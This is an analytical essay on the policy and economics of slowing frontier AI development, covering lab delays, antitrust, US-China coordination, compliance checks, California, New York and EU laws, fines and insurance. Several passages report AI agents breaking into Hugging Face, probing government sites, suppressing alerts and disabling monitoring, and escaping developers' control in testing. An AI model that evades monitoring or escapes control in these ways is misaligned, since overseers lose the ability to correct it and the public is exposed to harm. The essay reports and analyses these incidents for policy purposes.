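| November 30 | Anthropic | Delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January | It wanted better alignment and better security for its model weights |

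OpenAI had its own reasons to prevent another incident like the one at Hugging Face, so its delays show only that a company will slow down to protect itself, which it would do in either game. After the September pause, OpenAI said it expected to "hit pause" again as AI developed (KQED, *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites*). It announced the delay of GPT-6.1 Astra one day before AI executives met President Trump at the White House (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). By November, the testing firm Artificial Analysis was ranking that model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, so the delay did not keep OpenAI out of the market for long.

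OpenAI had good commercial reason to hurry when it paused in August, which makes the pause more impressive. Liu (2026) reported for the Chinese outlet Yicai that OpenAI's second-quarter revenue had grown to $6.7 billion, while its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion. Anthropic's revenue for the same quarter exceeded $11.5 billion. But some people online suspected the pause was marketing, or wondered whether labs would start using safety to explain training runs that had gone badly. Liu points out that outsiders can hardly tell these apart from a pause made for safety.

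Anthropic's delay is more informative because the company said that no incident or specific concern had prompted it. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the essay in which Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because US frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Lifland estimates that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this estimate is slightly too low. They differ because Amodei counts the weeks before training starts, while Lifland estimates how much progress Anthropic will lose. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay, so the training run can use better methods when it begins.

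The amount of progress lost affects what the delay reveals about incentives. If Anthropic were three months ahead of a rival, giving up six weeks of progress would erase almost half its lead. Giving up three days would erase about 3 percent, and a company in a prisoner's dilemma might easily accept that in return for a better reputation. The delay also sets Anthropic back further than estimated if the company moves people away from capabilities research. A commenter on StanislavKrym's post says the company is moving a significant number of researchers to alignment and safety.

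Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day it announced the delay, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). This does not fit the prediction that investors will punish any restraint. But the company had been public for only eleven days, and one day's trading can't show whether investors liked the delay or bought for another reason.

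Amodei concedes that staying in the lead also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this is a poor trade if the safety practices rivals copy are inadequate.

The delays show that companies will make some sacrifices before others agree to do the same, but not that a company would let a rival overtake it. Before risking that, each would probably want assurance that the others were slowing down too, which competitors can't freely give one another.

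### Antitrust law

American antitrust law forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, but it lets each company decide on its own to slow down. A company that does so is exposed if its rivals race ahead. A promise to wait only if rivals also wait would protect the company, and it is the most useful promise in a stag hunt, where each company prefers to slow down if the others do. However, it looks more like an illegal agreement than a unilateral delay does.

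On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, the Associated Press reported. To customers, an agreement to delay better models can look like a cartel's agreement to produce less. The companies could use the same meetings to solve a technical problem and to limit competition, as the southern railroads did in the 1880s.

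Amodei asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that companies could discuss safety. Altman replied that safety work did not need to wait for one. Both could be right if they meant different kinds of cooperation. Members of the Frontier Model Forum already share warnings under rules designed to comply with antitrust law. An agreement on how fast to develop new models would restrict competition much more directly.

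In November, the US Chamber of Commerce published antitrust experts' views on a formal exemption from antitrust law. Most opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance may be enough for joint work on tests and security. An exemption for agreements on the speed of development would need strict limits, since companies could use it to protect their profits. Alternatively, a law could impose the same waiting period on every company, as Amodei proposes, so that the companies would not need an agreement with one another.

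### Companies that stay out

Such a law would also bind companies that refuse to join a voluntary slowdown. One defector can spoil such a slowdown, as in some stag hunts, so a lab with more rivals must be more confident in each of them. With *r* at 25 percent, a lab with one rival must be 50 percent sure that the rival will slow down too, while a lab with four must be about 84 percent sure of each.

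In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies that are behind make restraint particularly difficult. In the equilibrium with restraint, the trailing firm races until it catches up, while the leader may slow down and allow it to do so. Leaders will accept this only if they fear a disaster more than losing their lead. If safety research is too far behind, the leader prefers to race forever because waiting for the research to catch up would take too long.

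Members of a slowdown agreement could make staying out less attractive by denying non-members advanced chips and access to large data centers, much as the ozone treaty restricted trade with non-members.

### China

No American law can bind Chinese developers. Amodei writes that US companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. The gap between published models may be smaller. Sebastian Raschka calculated that on December 3 the best Chinese model with downloadable weights was about three months behind the best closed model available to the public. That comparison excludes the stronger models that American companies have not released.

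How much this limits an American slowdown depends on how much time safety research needs. Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk, and he wants to restrict China's access to chips, which could lengthen the American lead. Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years. The United States doesn't have that long a lead, so it would need an agreement with China.

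Lifland would pause AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the United States was serious, and then negotiate. If China still seemed determined to race, American companies would resume development as slowly as they could without losing the race. A pause would be a more convincing signal than a speech because the United States would have to give something up. But China might use the pause to catch up, and a lead of only three months could disappear before the negotiations were over.

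US export controls on chips may not give China a reason to slow down AI development. The ozone treaty's trade bans worked as an incentive because a country could escape them by obeying the treaty's limits. If the United States keeps its controls whatever China does, China can't escape them by slowing down. The United States could encourage cooperation by offering to relax the controls in return for limits on Chinese AI development that it could verify, but this would give up some of the lead that the controls protect.

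Fudenberg and Koh mention two works that outline how a harsher threat might lead the United States and China to cooperate. If either country raced ahead, the other could sabotage or destroy its data centers. This could deter cheating without a world government, but each side would have to identify violations correctly, since a mistaken attack could start a war.

The two governments have so far agreed on much less than a slowdown. After a summit in September, the United States announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to Axios. Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke reported that Trump said they agreed some "joint guardrails" were needed but gave no details, and that the Chinese account said AI should always remain under human control. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent also described an agreement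 to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America found no written statement of it.

A channel for reporting incidents is much easier to sustain than a slowdown. If an AI system escapes from a Chinese or American laboratory and attacks computers abroad, neither government wants the other to mistake the accident for an act of war. Each gains by using the channel as long as the other believes its messages. A slowdown requires each government to give up an advantage, so each will want proof that the other is slowing down too.

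### Checking compliance between states

Governments can see some parts of AI development from a distance. The largest data centers use as much electricity as a city, and satellites can photograph them. But a picture of a data center doesn't show whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

The oil tanker rules suggest regulating equipment where possible, because an inspector could see whether a ship had the right tanks but rarely caught it discharging oil. A limit on the number of advanced chips in a data center would have a similar advantage because inspectors could count the chips, though they would also have to look for hidden sites and smuggled chips. The limit would become less effective as researchers learned to do more with the same hardware.

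Lifland prefers a cap on the computing power that companies use for AI research. Companies could still serve customers, and no one would have to decide whether a model is too dangerous to train. However, this cap would be harder to check than a cap on all chips, because inspectors would need to know what each chip was doing.

The waiting period would be even harder to verify from outside. A company could start using a new model for research on the fifth day instead of the fifteenth without installing any equipment or releasing a product, so someone inside the company would have to check. Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for making limits on the pace of AI verifiable, and they could check compliance within one country. The United States and China would be much less willing to let each other's evaluators into their best laboratories, because the evaluators could learn how to build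 the next model.

Inspections would also have to be frequent. In the repeated two-lab game, when the prize was large and the race had an even chance of ending within a year, the labs kept their promise only if cheating would be detected within about five months. Counting chips at known data centers could detect cheating that quickly without revealing how either country trains its models. Finding a secret data center might take longer.

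## Laws in California, New York and the European Union

Governments may struggle to inspect each other's data centers, but each can demand documents from AI companies that do business in its territory and fine those that break its rules. California, New York and the European Union have passed such laws for frontier models. How well these laws work depends partly on how the fines compare with what a company gains by breaking the rules.

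### How large a fine has to be

Suppose a company would gain *G* by breaking a rule, for example by releasing a model before it has finished the tests it promised. If *p* is the chance that it will have to pay a fine of *F*, it has no financial reason to break the rule when

*pF* ≥ *G*.

If a company gains $500 million from a breach and has a 50 percent chance of paying the fine, the fine must be at least $1 billion to offset the gain. If the chance is only 10 percent, the fine must be at least $5 billion. The chance of paying, *p*, is lower than the chance of detection because the authorities must also win their case. Fines also tend to arrive late. If the company pays three years after the breach and discounts money at 10 percent a year, the $1 billion fine must rise to $1.33 billion.

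The fine can be smaller if the court also takes back the gain. The company then pays *F* + *G* if it loses the case, so the condition becomes *p*(*F* + *G*) ≥ *G*. At a 50 percent chance, a fine of $500 million is enough. But taking back the gain without a fine won't deter a company that has any chance of escaping, because at worst it ends up where it started.

### What the laws require

DLA Piper's *California law mandates increased developer transparency for large AI models* (2025) gives January 1, 2026 as the date California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amendment to it in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The EU's AI Act covers many uses of AI but has separate rules for general-purpose models.

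The table draws on the enacted text of SB 53 in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025); the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, which rewrote the RAISE Act; and *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by CSIS, a Washington think tank. The Next Web reported the EU's maximum fine and the date its enforcement powers began.

| | California | New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|
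| In force | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 | Enforceable since August 2026 |
| Who has the full set of duties | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue and a model that took more than 10²⁶ operations to train | The same | Developers of models that took at least 10²⁵ operations to train, or that the EU's AI Office designates |
| Deadline for reporting serious incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if somebody is in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
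| Who enforces it | Attorney general | Attorney general and a state office for AI | European Commission |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California requires large developers to publish a safety policy and follow it. The policy must describe how the company approaches ten topics, including danger thresholds, safeguards, outside evaluators and the security of model weights. With each new frontier model, the company must publish a summary of its risk assessments and say how much outsiders were involved. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models it uses internally. It may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless it makes them in good faith and they are reasonable at the time.

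Smaller frontier developers have some of these duties too, such as reporting incidents, but SB 53's fines apply only to large ones.

New York copied most of California's text. The original RAISE Act set fines of $10 million and $30 million, and the amendment cut them by 90 percent, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. The amended act still requires somewhat more than SB 53 in places. A safety policy must describe the company's methods "in detail", and the new state office can write further rules on reporting and publication.

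The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents, and maintain cybersecurity. These requirements are broad, so a voluntary code of practice details how to meet them. The code also covers dangers that the American laws leave out, such as large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

Many more models exceed the EU's lower threshold for computing power than exceed California's. CSIS cites estimates from Epoch AI, a research group, that three models were above California's threshold in May 2026 and about fifteen more were above the EU's. The true numbers are probably higher, because companies rarely publish how much computing power they use.

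### Enforcement after the Hugging Face break-in

The Hugging Face break-in was the most prominent AI safety incident in the first year of SB 53, California's new AI safety law, but state officials said it fell below the law's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). A reportable incident must generally cause death, injury or a catastrophe, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. An incident without such harm is reportable only if a model deceives its developer to get around controls, this happens outside a test designed to provoke it, and the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

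OpenAI later found that agents it used internally could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, which comes closer to meeting that exception. Whether this shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe is a matter of judgment, and OpenAI is the first to make it, when it decides whether to report.

After the break-in, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53 (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). A company in a stag hunt could sincerely want a law that also binds its rivals. A large company may also welcome rules that are expensive for smaller competitors, but SB 53 spares developers with less than $500 million in revenue most of the cost.

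On November 16, California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI under older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. The state's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safeguards and broke its own internal policies. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out over a problem every major AI lab has identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

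California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two defendants, plus any profits from the alleged violations, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). The total depends on what the court counts as a violation. The combined fines would be $400,000 if it counted 80 incidents, or $5 billion if it counted a million misled customers. The state also wants a court order requiring OpenAI to change its practices, which could matter more than the money.

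Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the break-in was reportable under the AI Act, but that similar incidents in future may not be. Some lawyers think a research exemption puts such tests entirely outside the law, according to The Next Web. As of December 4, the European Commission had not opened its planned investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic. New York can't enforce the RAISE Act until January.

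### Whether the penalties are large enough

A $1 million fine is enough to make a company publish a document. Suppose a risk report costs $200,000 to prepare. Anybody can see when a report is missing, so the fine works even if the attorney general sues only one time in five.

The same fine gives a company almost no reason to delay a valuable model. If releasing the model without delay would gain the company $500 million, and it had a 50 percent chance of being fined, it would have to face a thousand maximum fines under SB 53 before delaying became worthwhile. A prosecutor might count several violations in one release but is very unlikely to count a thousand.

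The EU's maximum fine is much closer to what the formula requires. At their second-quarter 2026 rates, OpenAI's annual revenue would be about $27 billion and Anthropic's at least $46 billion. Their maximum fines would be about $800 million and $1.4 billion. If each company had a 50 percent chance of paying, those fines would deter breaches worth up to $400 million and $690 million. This assumes that the Commission would impose the maximum, which it has not yet imposed on any developer of general-purpose models.

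The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market. For a company that earns $40 billion a year, a fifth of it in the EU, the maximum fine is $1.2 billion, but losing the European market for six months would cost $4 billion in sales. Similarly, oil tanker owners installed expensive equipment partly because ports could turn away ships without it. However, a ban would hurt European businesses that use the model, so companies may doubt that the Commission would impose one.

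New York has a weaker version of this power. A large developer may not operate a frontier model in the state without filing an ownership statement and paying its share of the new office's costs. But the fine for not filing is only $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year.

Investigations and lawsuits can expose facts a company would rather keep private. According to California's complaint, OpenAI admitted to the attorney general that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Xinhua reports that the company had publicly disclosed only 27 of these incidents. The attorney general also accuses OpenAI of refusing to provide details. If the case goes ahead, the state can ask a judge to order OpenAI to hand over documents. Rivals and customers may then learn things they would not find in any published safety policy.

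Whistleblowers can raise the chance of detection too. SB 53 protects employees who work on the risk of serious incidents if they reasonably believe that their company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. They can report to the attorney general or federal authorities, and large developers must also give them an anonymous internal channel. If whistleblowers raised the chance of a company being fined from 10 to 50 percent, the fine needed to deter a breach worth $500 million to the company would fall from $5 billion to $1 billion. New York's legislators removed similar protections from the RAISE Act before it passed.

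### Who chooses the danger thresholds

The laws have turned some of the companies' voluntary promises into duties, but they leave the most expensive decisions largely to the companies.

| Promise | California and New York | European Union |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a safety policy | Required | Required by the code of practice |
| Report serious incidents to the government | Required for a narrow set of incidents | Required for a wider set |
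| Admit outside evaluators | Optional, but the company must say how far it used them | Required by the code, with exceptions |
| Secure model weights | The company must describe its practices and follow them | Required |
| Set danger thresholds | The company chooses them | Largely the company's choice |
| Stop development at a threshold | Only if the company's own policy says so | No general duty, but the Commission can restrict sales |

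SB 53 makes it illegal for a company to break its own safety policy, so a court could now settle the kind of dispute that arose over GPT-5.3-Codex, but only the attorney general can bring such a case. A company can also rewrite its policy at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. It could therefore drop a promise to pause, as Anthropic did in February 2026, without breaking the law.

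The laws do little to help companies trust one another, either. Incident reports are exempt from California's public records law, and the state will publish only anonymous totals, starting in 2027. This secrecy may encourage honest reporting, but a developer can't tell from the totals whether a particular rival is being careful.

Supporters of this approach argue that nobody yet knows enough to write detailed rules. *Trust but Verify* (2026), from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, says governments may lock in bad policies if they act early and leave people exposed if they wait. It recommends letting companies design their own safety practices, since they have much of the expertise, while the government checks what they say and collects evidence for better rules. One author has since joined Anthropic and one adviser has joined OpenAI, though the argument's soundness doesn't depend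 on who makes it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the conservative think tank AEI, also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because the technology changes faster than detailed rules can.

The history of the bills also supports starting with modest requirements. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. According to CSIS, legislators removed mandatory outside evaluations from both SB 53 and the RAISE Act after industry opposed such requirements. Illinois has since passed a law that requires outside evaluations.

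Critics object that companies set the standards they are judged by. Yoshua Bengio, a prominent AI researcher who helped draft the EU's code, says they should not "grade their own homework." The American laws may also encourage companies to promise less. A prosecutor would have a simple case if xAI exceeded its numerical limit on lying, for example, but would find it much harder to sue a company that promised only "appropriate" safeguards.

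The argument that too little is known to set thresholds in law is stronger for some thresholds than for others. Nobody can say exactly when AI that speeds up its own development becomes too dangerous, but several companies already use a similar threshold for help with known biological and chemical weapons. A law could make that threshold a minimum for every large developer without settling the harder questions. Companies then couldn't drop below it when a rival gets ahead.

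### Federal law and state law

Congress has not passed a comparable law for frontier models. In 2025 it considered a ten-year ban on state AI laws but dropped it. That December, President Trump ordered his administration to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal funding from states with "onerous" ones. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a light national law that would preempt, or override, the states' laws.

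The administration became more worried about safety in April, after Anthropic gave Mythos, a model that could find thousands of software flaws by itself, a limited release. Officials considered requiring government review of such models before release. The June executive order made this review voluntary, according to CSIS. Trump has since backed the White House accord, which is also voluntary, and told foreign leaders in November that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported.

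Some members of Congress want to go much further than the states. In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a bill to ban superintelligent AI and pause the development of advanced AI. In November, Reason reported that Casar wanted the next Congress to prioritize a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Neither has become law.

AI companies have good reason to want a single national standard. But a federal law that overrode the states without imposing duties of its own would make publishing a safety policy and reporting incidents voluntary again in the United States. SB 53 and the RAISE Act already include a less drastic solution, which lets state officials accept a federal incident reporting system in place of their own if it is at least as strict.

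### Insurers as private enforcers

Insurers could do part of a regulator's work by charging careless companies more or refusing to cover them. They already help enforce safety standards for nuclear plants and oil tankers.

Suppose an AI disaster would cause $100 billion in damage, but the company responsible could pay only $20 billion. A precaution that costs $50 million a year would lower the annual chance of the disaster from 0.2 to 0.1 percent. It would prevent $100 million in expected damage each year but save the company only $20 million, so the company wouldn't take it. If the law required the company to carry $60 billion in insurance, and the insurer priced the risk accurately, the precaution would cut the premium by about $60 million a year, which is more than the precaution costs.

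Insurance can also make companies more reckless, because somebody else pays for the damage. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) sets out when insurance is likely to improve safety more than it encourages recklessness. It has the most room to improve safety when companies would otherwise take too little care because they couldn't pay for the damage, face strong competition or underestimate the danger. How much it helps depends on the type of company, risk and insurer, and on how the insurance market works. Trout thinks insurance is particularly promising for catastrophic accidents that harm people other than a company's customers.

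Frontier AI fits this description well, but Trout doesn't expect the market to solve the problem on its own. One option is to make insurance compulsory for catastrophic risks and encourage a specialized insurer or a mutual owned by the developers. The law would also have to stop a developer from insuring itself through a company it owns, since that insurer would have little reason to be strict. Ordinary insurers might also avoid strict inspections for fear of losing customers to competitors, like the auditors in Gujarat whom the polluting plants chose and paid.

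A mutual insurer would have more reason to inspect its members properly, because all of them would pay for one member's disaster. With only a few developers, though, one disaster could exhaust its funds. And insurers cover only damage a company is legally liable for. Neither SB 53 nor the RAISE Act requires developers to carry insurance, and the RAISE Act gives victims no new right to sue.
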